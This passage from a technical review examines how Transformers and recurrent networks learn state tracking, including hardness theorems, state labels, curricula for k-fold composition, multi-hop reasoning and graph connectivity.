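Chung and colleagues trained 13 kinds of recurrent model on sequences of up to 60 elements and tested them on up to 1,000. The two models whose updates could correct errors stayed at least 90 per cent accurate at length 1,000 on parity, counting modulo 6 and S₃. Most of the 11 models with linear updates failed before then, although a few lasted to 1,000 on individual tasks. A gated version of DeltaProduct lasted to 400 on S₃ with one layer and to 200 with two. Perfect accuracy at twice the training length therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the rule for all lengths.

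Another approach is to make the Transformer recurrent by applying the same layers repeatedly. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps, with only the final arrangement as the label. The number of passes through the layers equalled the number of swaps. The table shows how often the networks placed all five balls correctly.

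| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, 12 wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| One layer, repeated | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Four wider layers, repeated | 99.4% | 35.1% |

At 40 to 80 swaps, even the best networks with repeated layers performed close to chance. Adding standard sine-wave position codes to the network with one repeated layer reduced its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6 to 18.0 per cent, although it still learned the training lengths perfectly.

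### Whether state tracking needs recurrence

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that these failures come from the architecture. A Transformer that computes each state from the one before needs a new layer for every step, so it eventually runs out of layers. Lower layers at later positions also can't use states computed in higher layers. In a story about fishing, a model may identify "bank" as a river bank only in its deeper layers, too late for the lower layers to use when processing the next words. A chain of thought avoids the problem by feeding the state back in as text, but Mozer and colleagues consider this wasteful for routine tracking. They recommend networks that carry a state from one input step to the next, and argue that repeating layers is not enough for sequences of unlimited length.

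This depth argument applies to a network that updates the state one step at a time, but not to one that combines blocks. Mozer and colleagues accept that a logarithmic number of layers is enough for regular languages, but object that the proof shows only that such networks can be built, not that training finds them. Experiments have largely answered this objection for small machines at fixed lengths, since trained networks reached over 99 per cent accuracy on S₅ at length 100 and showed signs of combining blocks.

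The argument is stronger for machines with very many states. The general log-depth construction needs vectors with about as many dimensions as the machine has states. That is feasible for 120 states, but not for a 50-bit memory whose bits can affect one another arbitrarily, which has about 10^15 states. A recurrent network needs to store only the current state, although it still has to learn the update rule.

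Liu and colleagues replied to Delétang's study that failures on longer sequences are failures to extrapolate and don't show that a Transformer can't represent the machine. If the training data cover every length that will occur in use, extrapolation isn't needed. Ebrahimi and colleagues accept this in principle but found that covering every length can take a lot of data. For addition modulo 5 with lists of up to 20 numbers and a label at each position, their six-layer Transformer needed about 2 million training sequences, while an LSTM needed 80. With the running sums written out after the list, the Transformer needed about 1,700.

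## Whether the hardness results apply where training succeeds

The hardness theorems and the training experiments seem to contradict each other. The conflict fits into a short argument:

1. Finding a shortcut is computationally hard.
2. Gradient training finds shortcuts within ten hours on one graphics processor.
3. Therefore gradient training solves a problem that no efficient method can solve.

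Gradient descent on a network of moderate size is an efficient method, so if it solved the hard problems, the conjectures on which the hardness theorems rest would be false. The conclusion that it does solve them therefore can't be right as it stands. It follows only if "finding a shortcut" means the same thing in both premises.

### Known tables and exact answers

Liu and colleagues cite the result that deciding whether a known automaton contains a counter is PSPACE-complete. Building a log-depth shortcut doesn't require that decision, so the first premise is false for log-depth shortcuts. The networks of Li and colleagues most resembled this kind of shortcut.

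The two premises also use different standards of success. A shortcut must be right on every input, while the trained networks only had to do well on 2,048 random sequences. The difference is large for the automata in Cho and Huynh's proof, which check the transcript of a program's run and enter a dead state after any mistake. A random sequence almost always contains a mistake within the first few symbols, so a network that always answered "dead" would score close to 100 per cent without any information about the counter. Such an automaton is hard to analyse because of its behaviour on one very long and very unlikely input.

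### Machines of 120 states

The statistical query (SQ) theorem of Giapitzakis and colleagues is closer to the experiments, because its learner works only from data and the words are uniformly random. The theorem gives growth rates, but the lemmas behind it contain explicit constants, so one can calculate what the proof requires for the 120 states of S₅ and compare that with the S₅ experiment.

| | SQ theorem at 120 states | S₅ experiment |
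|---|---|---|
| Machines the learner must tell apart | 120!, about 7 × 10^198 | 1 |
| Symbols | about 173 million | 8 |
| Sequence length | about 110,000 | 100 |
| Starting state | random | fixed |
| Labels | final state only | state after every symbol |

The theorem's figures are sizes where the proof works, and the problem might already be hard at smaller ones. But the proof breaks down at length 100. Suppose two machines from the hard family are in the same state. A random symbol separates them only if it involves that state, which has probability 2/120, and acts in just one of the two machines, which has probability 1/2. The probability that they are still together after 100 symbols is (119/120)^100, or 43 per cent, while two unrelated machines would be in the same state less than 1 per cent of the time. The machines are still strongly correlated at this length, so the theorem gives no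 bound.

The small size of the S₅ machine doesn't by itself explain why training succeeds. With 120 states and eight symbols, there are 120^960 possible transition tables, about 10^1996, so no learner can try them all. A program with the S₅ table built in would need no data, which is why a theorem about a large class can't show that any single member is hard to learn. But a randomly initialized Transformer has no such table, so something in the data must guide training.

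### What the state labels reveal

Liu and colleagues' labels give the true state after every symbol, so each position in a training sequence shows a complete transition, made up of the previous state, the symbol and the next state. S₅ has 120 × 8 = 960 transitions. If every position is equally likely to show any of them, it takes about 7,150 positions on average (960 × (ln 960 + 0.58)) for all of them to appear. That is about 70 sequences of 100 symbols, or fewer than five training batches.

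The visits are only roughly uniform because every sequence starts in the same state. However, Liu and colleagues used eight shuffles rather than the two needed to generate the whole group, partly because the extra ones make the states mix faster.

This suggests a very simple learner:

1. Copy every transition in the training data into a table.
2. Use the table to write down the weights of the log-depth shortcut.

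For S₅ at length 100, this learner produces a seven-layer Transformer that is correct on every sequence. Liu and colleagues trained on at least 8,000 times as many sequences as the learner needs.

The table learner is also efficient when some states are rare. Take any one transition and let p be the probability that a random sequence uses it. The transition causes an error on a new sequence only if the new sequence uses it and none of the m training sequences did. The probability of this is p(1 − p)^m, which is never more than 1/(2.718m). Adding this up over all transitions bounds the expected share of new sequences with any error by

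|Q|·|Σ| / (2.718m),

where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| the number of symbols. For S₅, about 35,000 sequences bring this below 1 per cent, whatever the distribution of the sequences and whatever their length.

The same argument applies to the machines in the hardness proofs if the labels give every state. A statistical query learner that sees only final labels needs trillions of queries for the 20-state version of Giapitzakis and colleagues' family of machines. With a label at every step, about 97,000 sequences would show all 9.7 million transitions.

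The table learner also doesn't need individual examples, which matters because gradient descent works with averages. One query can measure how often the previous state is q, the symbol is σ and a particular binary digit of the next state is 1. For S₅ this frequency is either 0 or about 1/960, so a tolerance of 1/2,000 is enough to distinguish the two. The next state has seven binary digits, so 6,720 such queries recover the whole table. State labels thus remove the obstacle for SQ learners as well.

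*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this contrast in general terms. With a label for every state, learning a semiautomaton reduces to predicting the next state from the current state and symbol, which is efficient if the learner can fit such predictions efficiently. With a label for only the final state, learning is intractable under the cryptographic assumptions of Kearns and Valiant. In the worst case, both approaches need a number of labels proportional to the length of the sequence, even for a modest error, so the difference is in computation rather than in the number of labels.

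### A hundred questions per sequence

The table learner shows that the training data contain enough information and that no hardness theorem prevents an efficient method from using it. But it does this by reading two neighbouring labels together, which gradient training of a Transformer doesn't do. The networks of Liu and colleagues never receive a state as input, and each label serves only as the target for its own position.

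The label at position t gives the state that the first t symbols lead to, and the loss treats predicting each label as a separate problem. A sequence of 100 symbols therefore provides 100 problems, with lengths from 1 to 100, each labeled only at its end. This makes the set-up closer to that of the hardness theorems than it first appears. The long problems are of the kind that the theorems cover, and the network gets no more help with each of them than a learner with only final labels.

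The theorems don't cover short inputs. With eight shuffles, there are only 8 possible inputs at position 1, 64 at position 2 and 512 at position 3. All of them occur many times during training, so a network can memorize the answers. The proof of Giapitzakis and colleagues needs long inputs because machines are easy to distinguish by averages when inputs are short. State labels at these early positions therefore give gradient descent a strong signal from the start, much as training on shorter versions of the task would.

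Some observations fit this account. Li and colleagues found that networks that join blocks became accurate on short prefixes before longer ones. He and colleagues found that networks too shallow for the whole sequence still tracked a prefix of it. These findings don't prove that the short questions make the long ones learnable. A direct test would remove the labels from the early positions and keep those at the end.

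### Labels that hide part of the state

If informative labels are the reason for success, weaker labels should make training harder. Liu and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one set of experiments, every position had a label that showed only part of the state. The sequences had 40 symbols, and the networks had 16 layers for S₅ and 8 for the other tasks. The scores are the best of 25 runs.

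| Task | What the label showed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets of eight types | the innermost open bracket | 100.0% |
| Line of nine cells | whether the walker was at a wall | 100.0% |
| S₅ | the first digit of the current permutation | 99.6% |
| Counter modulo 4 | whether the count was 0 | 99.9% |
| Circular track with four places | the place but not the direction | 100.0% |
| Repetitions of "abab" | whether the string was acceptable | 100.0% |

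An LSTM scored 100 per cent on every task. Some of the Transformers' scores are less impressive than they look. A network that always answered "not at a wall" would be right about 78 per cent of the time on the line, and one that always answered "not 0" would be right 75 per cent of the time on the counter. In one of the two versions of the "abab" task, the input was always "ababab…", so a network could find the answer from the position alone.

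The labels also hid less than they seem to. A walker who is at a wall after an L move must be in cell 1, and from then on the moves determine the cell. On the circular track, the change of place after an "advance" reveals the direction. For S₅, if the digit gives the place of object 1, the next digit depends only on the current digit and the next shuffle, so the labels fully describe a smaller machine with five states. (If the digit instead gives the object in first place, the network also has to keep track of the others.)

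In each of these tasks, a few labels and the symbols between them soon determine the hidden state. The hard cases lack this property. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' next-symbol construction, every label before the last informative position is the same for all inputs, so having many labels doesn't help. Their result also holds if the learner sees rejected strings as well as accepted ones. Liu and colleagues' experiments therefore show that Transformers don't need the full state in every label, but the experiments don't test labels that carry no information until the end.

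### Labels that are missing

In the other set of experiments, labels showed the full state, but each position had a label only with probability p. The sequences had 100 symbols, with 25 runs for each value of p. As the labels became sparser, the Transformers kept up with the LSTMs on parity but fell behind on S₅.

The hardness theorems don't explain this failure, because the table learner could have recovered the machine from the same data. A transition is visible whenever two neighbouring labels are both present, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.1, each sequence shows one transition on average, so about 7,150 sequences are enough to show all 960. At p = 0.01, about 715,000 are enough, which is within the range Liu and colleagues used for their main experiment.

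The extreme case is a single label at the end of each sequence. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this with labeling every position by measuring how many training sequences of a fixed length a network needs in each case. With every position labeled, their six-layer Transformer learned parity from 644 sequences at length 20 and about 1,200 at length 30. With only final labels, it learned from 364 sequences at length 10 but failed at lengths 20 and 30. At length 20, it failed on new sequences even after training on nearly all of the 1,048,576 possible ones.

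Recurrent networks learn better from final labels, but they can fail too. An LSTM learned parity from final labels with 252 sequences at length 20 and 309 at length 30. It failed to learn addition modulo 5 from final labels at length 20, though 39 sequences were enough when every position had a label.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, found a similar difference in a more realistic setting. They turned permutation tracking into records of interactive programming sessions, where commands that change variables alternate with print commands that reveal their values. Transformers failed on this task, while linear recurrent networks with sufficiently flexible updates did well. But linear recurrent networks could do worse than non-linear ones when some of the changes were not fully visible in the text.

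### Typical machines

Many hardness theorems concern the worst case, and a typical machine may be much easier to learn. Cheng's algorithm for random automata shows this even when each word has only one label. Earlier results relied on richer labels, such as the state that each word reaches or, in 1997 work by Freund and colleagues that Cheng cites, a label at every step of a random walk.

A final label alone therefore does not make learning hard. The machine must also preserve the effect of early symbols, which random automata lose when their runs merge. Merging may also help explain which machines were easiest in Liu and colleagues' experiments. One or two layers were enough for the bounded line, where runs that start in different cells merge at the walls.

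But 16 of the 19 machines in the main experiment are groups, whose symbols only permute the states. A random table with 120 states and two symbols has this property with probability less than 10^−101. A theorem that allows a small fraction of exceptions therefore may not hold for S₅. Cheng's algorithm is also unlike gradient descent.

For machines that only permute their states, the hardness results can apply to typical cases as well as the worst ones. For example, the bound for hidden-subset parities applies to almost every parity in the class, so a typical one is hard for an SQ learner given final labels and long random words. The S₅ experiment avoids this difficulty because it uses short sequences, a small alphabet and state labels, not because S₅ is an unusually easy group.

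### Whether ordinary training is enough in general

Giapitzakis and colleagues doubt that conventional gradient training is enough for Transformers to learn semiautomata in general, and they suggest studying alternatives such as curricula and reinforcement learning.

This view is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues. The hardness theorem concerns the whole class of semiautomata and learners that see only final states, while their experiments cover 19 small machines and use state labels. The theorem also leaves open the case of small alphabets and short words.

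The strongest support for their pessimism comes from experiments that the theorem doesn't cover. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo m, with a label at every position. There are m² transitions, so one can estimate how many sequences the table learner would need. The table compares this estimate with their results for sequences of 20 numbers. Their recurrent network has one layer and multiplies its memory by a matrix that depends on the input.

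| Modulus | Transitions | Sequences that show every transition (estimate) | Recurrent network | Six-layer Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 225 | 67 | 66 | 23,300 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,050 | 1,100 | not learned |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,900 | 4,300 | not learned |

The recurrent network needed about as much data as it takes to see each transition once. The Transformer needed about 350 times as much for modulus 15, and for the larger moduli it failed with up to 16 million sequences. Insufficient depth is probably not the reason, because combining 20 numbers pairwise takes only five layers. A larger network or longer training might have succeeded, since each run stopped after at most 250,000 steps.

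Ordinary training of Transformers can thus fail on problems that other methods solve easily. The hardness theorems don't explain these failures, and they didn't rule out the successes on S₅. The state labels make the learning problem tractable, but how much of the available information a network extracts depends on its architecture and training.

### Why training arrives at a parallel solution

The premise-by-premise comparison removes the contradiction and shows that an efficient method exists for the data in the S₅ experiment, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds a good solution in a Transformer. The table learner naturally produces a step-by-step rule, which a 13-layer network can't apply 100 times. The network needs some way to combine many symbols at once, and the labels contain no examples of this.

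In the log-depth shortcut, for example, position 8 first computes the combined effect of symbols 5 to 8 and then joins it to that of symbols 1 to 4. The labels show the effects of symbols 1 to 4 and 1 to 8, but not of 5 to 8. For a group, one can calculate the missing effect by undoing the effect of symbols 1 to 4 and then applying that of 1 to 8. But the loss neither requires the network to represent this effect nor directly rewards it for doing so.

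One possible explanation is that a Transformer uses the same weights at every position. Training on the label at position 2 teaches the network to compose two symbols. The same weights could then compose symbols 7 and 8, giving the next layer a useful result to build on. This is a conjecture, and Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that Transformers share little between sequence lengths counts against it, at least for modular addition.

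The mathematical theory of training doesn't yet cover this case. Marchetti and colleagues proved that two-layer networks that start from very small weights learn the product of a sequence of group elements one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the elements. Irreducible representations are the basic matrix descriptions from which one can build every function on the group. To learn the task perfectly, these two-layer networks need a width that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Marchetti and colleagues also show that deeper networks can avoid this by combining neighbouring pairs in a logarithmic number of layers, but they construct those networks by hand.

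## Conditions under which training provably finds a shortcut

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent finds a log-depth solution to a task related to the word problem. The proof requires a simplified Transformer and training data that include shorter versions of the task.

### Known and hidden permutations

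The task, k-fold composition, is to follow one object through 2k shuffles when only half of them are visible. The object can be in any of N places. The input gives a starting place x and k permutations σ_1, …, σ_k, which are random and differ from example to example. Between them come k hidden permutations π_1, …, π_k, which are the same in every example and never appear in the input. The answer is the object's final place,

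f(x) = σ_k(π_k( … σ_2(π_2(σ_1(π_1(x)))) … )).

Suppose there are three places and k = 2. The hidden permutations are 231 and 213, and the visible ones, given in the input, are 132 and 312. An object that starts in place 1 moves to place 2 (hidden), then to place 3 (visible), stays there (hidden) and ends in place 2 (visible).

Wang and colleagues compare this to answering a question that needs both a text and background knowledge. For example, a text may state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. A reader must already know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays.

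Learning the task means finding the hidden permutations. With N = 5 and k = 16, there are about 2 × 10^33 possible combinations. The task resembles tracking one object in S_N, except that the hidden part of the rule changes from step to step.

### Composing by looking up

A Transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can solve the task if k is a power of two. Each input permutation takes up N positions, and position (i, j) holds σ_i(j), the place where σ_i sends an object in place j. In the first layer, position (i, j) copies from position (i, π_i(j)). It then holds the result of step i, which applies π_i and then σ_i.

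Each later layer doubles the number of steps. After the first layer, position (i, j) holds the place m that an object in place j reaches in step i. In the second layer, position (i, j) copies from position (i + 1, m), which holds the place that an object in place m reaches in step i + 1. Position (i, j) then holds the result of both steps. In the third layer it copies from a position two steps ahead, and in the fourth from a position four steps ahead. In the example above, position (1, 1) copies a 3 from position (1, 2) in the first layer and a 2 from position (2, 3) in the second.

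The log-depth shortcut of Liu and colleagues composes blocks in the feed-forward stage. Here attention composes them, because every place has its own position to copy from. For N = 5 and k = 16, the network needs five layers and vectors of 560 numbers.

### Why full-length examples are not enough

If every training example has the full length k, a statistical query (SQ) learner, which receives only averages over the data, needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k. Yet about kN log N examples, on the order of a hundred for N = 5 and k = 16, contain enough information to find the hidden permutations.

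The difficulty is that a partly correct guess looks almost worthless. Suppose a learner guesses all the hidden permutations and gets a fraction a of the N places right in each. Follow an object through the true shuffles and through the guessed ones. Every hidden permutation can separate the two paths, and the random input permutations then scatter them. The guess predicts the final place better than chance by

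(1 − 1/N) · ((aN − 1)/(N − 1))^k.

With five places, chance accuracy is 20 per cent. A guess that has three of the five places right in every hidden permutation beats chance by 5 percentage points at k = 4, but by only about 0.001 points at k = 16. When k is large, a learner that improves its guess gradually therefore gains almost no accuracy until the guess is nearly correct.

For a single step, the same formula gives a − 1/N, so every extra correct place raises the accuracy visibly, which is why shorter examples help.

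### One layer per stage

The curriculum of Wang and colleagues has log₂ k + 1 stages. In the first stage, the labels give the result of one step, and the number of steps doubles with each stage until it reaches k. Each example starts from a random place and at a random step i, and a composition that runs past step k continues from step 1.

All attention scores start at zero, so every position receives a plain average over the whole input and the network can only guess. In the first stage, the label for a query at position (i, j) is σ_i(π_i(j)), and the loss falls if attention moves towards positions that hold this value. Among the N positions that write out σ_i, the value is always at (i, π_i(j)). Every other input permutation also contains the value, but its position varies between examples because the permutations are random and independent. These accidental matches cancel in the average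 over examples.

The gradient step therefore changes the score that position (i, j) gives to position (i, m) in proportion to

1 − 1/N if m = π_i(j), and −1/N otherwise.

The single step on the attention scores is so large that almost all the attention then goes to the right position, so the first layer now encodes all k hidden permutations.

In the second stage, position (i, j) already holds the place m that the object reaches in step i. The label is the object's place after steps i and i + 1. Position (i + 1, m) always holds that value, and other positions hold it only by chance. By the same argument, the second layer learns to copy from position (i + 1, m) in one gradient step. The third layer then learns to copy from two steps ahead, the fourth from four steps ahead, and so on.

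The later layers only join results from the layers below and contain no information about the hidden permutations, which the network learns entirely from the one-step examples.

Each layer is slightly imprecise, but Wang and colleagues prove that the total error grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Each stage needs at least on the order of k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For N = 5 and k = 16, that is about 1 billion, not far below N^k, which is about 150 billion. For k = 32, k⁴N⁶ is about 16 billion and N^k is about 2 × 10^22, so the advantage over exponential growth is clear only for longer compositions.

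### Mixing short and long examples

In a second theorem, Wang and colleagues train on the sum of the losses for all the lengths 1, 2, 4, …, k from the start, so the examples don't have to come in order. The layers still learn one after another. A layer whose attention scores are all zero outputs the same average for every query, so the layer above it gets zero gradient. The second layer receives a useful gradient only after the first has learned single steps.

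On average over the data, using this mixed loss is the same as training the network to predict the results of several lengths for each input.

### Simplifications and experiments

The theorems depend on several choices that ordinary training doesn't make:

- The network consists of attention layers with one head each and has no feed-forward stages. Every position can read later positions as well as earlier ones.
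- Each layer writes its result to a separate section of the vector, so the vectors have kN(3 + log₂ k) numbers.
- Wang and colleagues set the value matrices, which determine what a head copies, to the pattern of the hand-built solution. These matrices contain nothing about the hidden permutations. But if they started at zero, their average gradient would be zero too, so the argument doesn't explain how a network would learn them.
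- There is one very large gradient step per layer, with separate output weights for each length.
- The length k is a power of two.

Wang and colleagues tested this set-up with N = 5. A five-layer network trained in stages learned 16-fold composition, and the loss for each length fell to zero after its stage. A four-layer network trained on the mixed loss learned 8-fold composition.

In another experiment in the same paper, a standard Transformer with feed-forward stages, learned input codes and the Adam optimiser learned 4-fold composition from a mixture of 100,000 one-, two- and four-step examples, but failed when all the examples had four steps. This supports the theorem's main prediction outside its assumptions, but only at a length where two doublings are enough.

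### Following chains of lookups

Experiments on a similar task show doubling in ordinary Transformers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, had networks follow chains of repeated letters. For example, the sequence "baebcabebdea" ends in "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the answer after one hop is "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c".

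Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, again by doubling. They then trained networks with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with a random number of hops between 0 and 16. Six layers handled up to 16 hops, five layers up to eight and four layers up to four, which matches the construction. In a six-layer network, attention heads in the last four layers pointed 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, which is close to doubling but not exactly it. According to Wang and colleagues, Sanford and colleagues also found training difficult unless the data included smaller numbers of hops.

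Results are weaker without the short chains. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports a single run with 32 hops, 256 letters and a label only for the final answer. A six-layer Transformer got 61 per cent right, where guessing among four letters gives 25 per cent. The construction of Sanford and colleagues needs seven layers for 32 hops, so the shortfall may be due to having one layer too few as well as to the lack of short chains.

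Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much a curriculum reduces the number of training questions needed. They trained small GPT-2 networks on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", without letting them write out intermediate names. The larger data set has 500 people and 20 kinds of relation. The table shows how many questions of the target length the networks needed.

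| Hops | Training on that length only | Curriculum from short to long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The amount of training data needed depends mainly on the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops.

Mixing in the shorter questions without ordering them gave only modest gains, and four hops still took 2 million questions. The gains are smaller than the second theorem of Wang and colleagues would suggest. In the proof, the layers learn in sequence because of a separation between them that ordinary training lacks. The tasks also differ, because here all the facts are in the weights, not the input.

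The networks of Yao and colleagues also didn't learn a shortcut. Patching experiments showed that they looked up one hop after another in successive layers. Yao and colleagues prove that depth must grow in proportion to the number of hops k if the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question:

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where L is the number of layers, p the number of bits per number, d the vector length and H the number of heads. For the smallest GPT-2, with vectors of 768 numbers, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the layer-by-layer lookup. A likelier reason is that the network had 12 layers for at most four hops and so had no need for anything faster.

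### State labels as a built-in curriculum

The theorem for mixed lengths may help explain why Liu and colleagues' training worked. With their state labels, each sequence contains a problem of every length, so the labels may act as a curriculum that presents all the lengths at once. The theorem supports this hypothesis by analogy but doesn't prove it.

The analogy is incomplete because the short problems start in different places. In the curriculum of Wang and colleagues, they can start at any step, so the labels include the results that each layer has to combine, such as the effect of steps 5 to 8, whereas state labels always describe the sequence from its first symbol. Sharing weights between positions might make up for this in a semiautomaton, but not in k-fold composition, where each step has its own hidden permutation.

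Labels after every step would remove the statistical-query (SQ) obstacle in k-fold composition. A learner that has found π_1 to π_{t−1} can compute where the object is before step t, then find π_t from averages over the data. But this learner finds the permutations one at a time, and no theorem shows that gradient descent would find a log-depth solution from the same labels.

Existing experiments test the hypothesis only indirectly. He and colleagues' networks learned no group when the only label was the final product. Jung and colleagues also used only final labels, but they trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, and their networks learned to solve those lengths. This suggests that including short problems in training matters more than labeling every position. However, Jung and colleagues' best networks applied the same layers repeatedly, and ten swaps is a short sequence.

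If the state labels already include the short problems, adding a curriculum should change little. Li and colleagues used a length curriculum while keeping the state labels, and it had no obvious effect on which algorithm the networks learned. All five networks mastered the first 25 shuffles. They differed only when they moved on to 50, where the associative networks carried over what they had learned but the parity-associative ones did not.

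*PAR* (2026) compares training with and without step labels on S₅, using a network that repeats its layers. Most methods that used only final answers lost much of their accuracy on longer sequences. One of them, prefix self-distillation, kept 85 per cent at 16 times the training length, and fine-tuning with stretched position codes brought some networks to 99.7 per cent. Step labels therefore help but aren't necessary in such a network. However, the comparison mainly concerns longer sequences, while the hypothesis is about learning at the training length.

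Liu and colleagues' experiment with missing labels doesn't settle the question either, because they removed labels at random. Some labels therefore remained at every position, and so for every length. None of these studies removed only the early labels.

### One representation at a time

For groups, the theory of training is most developed for two-layer networks. Marchetti and colleagues describe training from very small weights as alternating between two phases. All neurons start dormant, with weights close to zero. In the first phase, each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. In the second, a set of neurons that has found such a direction grows quickly and fits one irreducible representation of the group. The phases then repeat with the neurons that are still dormant and the error that is left.

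The network learns next the representation ρ with the largest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C_ρ n_ρ)^((k−1)/2),

where k is the sequence length, n_ρ is the size of the matrices in ρ, and C_ρ is 1 if ρ is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 if not. The term ‖x̂[ρ]‖ measures how strongly the input codes express ρ. If every group element has its own separate input code, this term is 1 for every representation, and networks learn small matrices first.

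For S₅, the smallest non-trivial representation is the sign, which records whether a shuffle is odd or even. It has 1×1 matrices and a value of 1. The next smallest have 4×4 matrices and a value of 1/2 for k = 2 but 1/512 for k = 10. The theory therefore predicts that two-layer networks learn the parity of the shuffles first, and that this bias grows with sequence length.

Deeper Transformers show a similar tendency. Li and colleagues' parity-associative networks learned parity first, and several of He and colleagues' networks learned only the sign. But Li and colleagues' associative networks improved on parity and state together, so the two-layer theory doesn't apply directly to deeper Transformers.

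The width is exponential because each neuron in this theory raises a weighted sum of its inputs to the power k, and the network has to compute a product by combining such powers. For two inputs, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For k inputs, the corresponding identity uses all 2^k combinations of plus and minus signs. To add k numbers modulo n, a network needs about (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊n/2⌋ neurons. Adding 10 numbers modulo 5 takes 11,264 neurons, and adding 100 numbers would take about 10^32. The results of 2,205 training runs were consistent with this formula.

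These training results also assume that the loss averages over every possible sequence and that the activation function is a polynomial. Marchetti and colleagues also assume without proof that newly active neurons keep the representation they have learned.

Marchetti and colleagues built their deeper networks by hand, including the log-depth network and a recurrent network whose width doesn't depend on k. Recurrent networks trained on pairs of counters learned one representation at a time, and their internal weights resembled those of the hand-built recurrent network. Marchetti and colleagues call this partial evidence, and they offer no comparable evidence for the log-depth network.

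### Connections in a graph

Harder training examples can also keep a network from learning the right algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of determining which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. Let A be a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that are linked or identical, and a 0 for every other pair. Multiplying A by itself shows which nodes are at most two links apart. An attention layer in the paper's simplified Transformer multiplies three such tables, so each layer triples the distance covered. The paper proves that L layers can handle every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^L links apart, and that non-negative weights cannot exceed this limit.

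There is also an easy heuristic of predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many links. It usually works on random graphs but fails on two separate clusters when all the nodes within each cluster are linked to each other.

Ye and colleagues split a Transformer's weights into a part that multiplies matrices and a part that counts links, and prove that the training data determine which one the model relies on. Unconnected graphs push the counting part's weights down, because it predicts connections that don't exist. Connected nodes more than 3^L links apart, where L is the number of layers, push them up, because the multiplying part can't detect connections that long. If the first effect outweighs the second, training drives the counting part to zero.

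The proof assumes non-negative weights that treat all nodes alike, and it uses averages over all random graphs. Its prediction also held for a standard two-layer Transformer. After training on random graphs with 20 nodes, the network was nearly perfect on new random graphs but got almost no graph right when the test graphs were two separate chains. When it was trained only on graphs within its reach of nine links, it succeeded on the chains.

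Training examples can also be too easy. One-layer networks can handle paths of up to three links, but those trained only on graphs with paths of at most two links didn't learn to handle three. Training worked best when the longest paths in the data matched the longest the network could handle.

A similar effect may occur in state tracking. A network too shallow to track 64 shuffles still receives labels for them, and training on those labels can reinforce partial answers such as the sign of the product. This might help explain why He and colleagues' shallow networks learned only such regularities, but it is a conjecture by analogy.

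### Learning from written-out steps

Other proofs concern networks that write out intermediate results, usually for parity on a hidden subset of k bits. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that training on correct intermediate parities makes this task strictly easier to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) measures the effect experimentally on the parity of the first half of the bits. Learning this directly takes a number of training steps that grows exponentially with the number of bits, but Transformers learned it efficiently for up to 200 of 400 bits when the running parities were written out.

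The type of feedback affects how a network learns the steps of a computation. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, analysed a one-layer Transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output. The runs combine the k relevant bits in pairs, so log₂ k runs are enough, as in a log-depth shortcut but with repeated runs instead of layers. If the network receives a reward for every correct step, it learns all the steps in a single update. If training instead compares the steps it generates to fixed correct labels, the network learns one step per update, because a later label is useful only once the earlier steps are right. A reward for the final answer alone gives almost no information about which bits matter.

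Even when a Transformer trains on written intermediate steps, it may also need short examples. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), the gradient vanished when a one-layer Transformer trained directly on the steps for parity. Training worked after shorter sequences were added with an easier question, whether the first and last symbols match. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports that a curriculum reduced the number of examples needed for a parity task from about a million to about 200.

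*Learning through Internalization* (2026) trains a network to compute parity in a single pass by first teaching it to write out all k intermediate parities. Training then removes these steps one at a time, until the network gives the answer directly from the input. The target is easy for this network because its activation function already equals the remainder modulo 2 on whole numbers, so training only has to find the relevant bits, not the rule for parity.

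### Searching a graph

Path-finding is a more complex task than parity because a network may have to try several routes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer Transformer to write out paths in trees, where only one path connects any two nodes.

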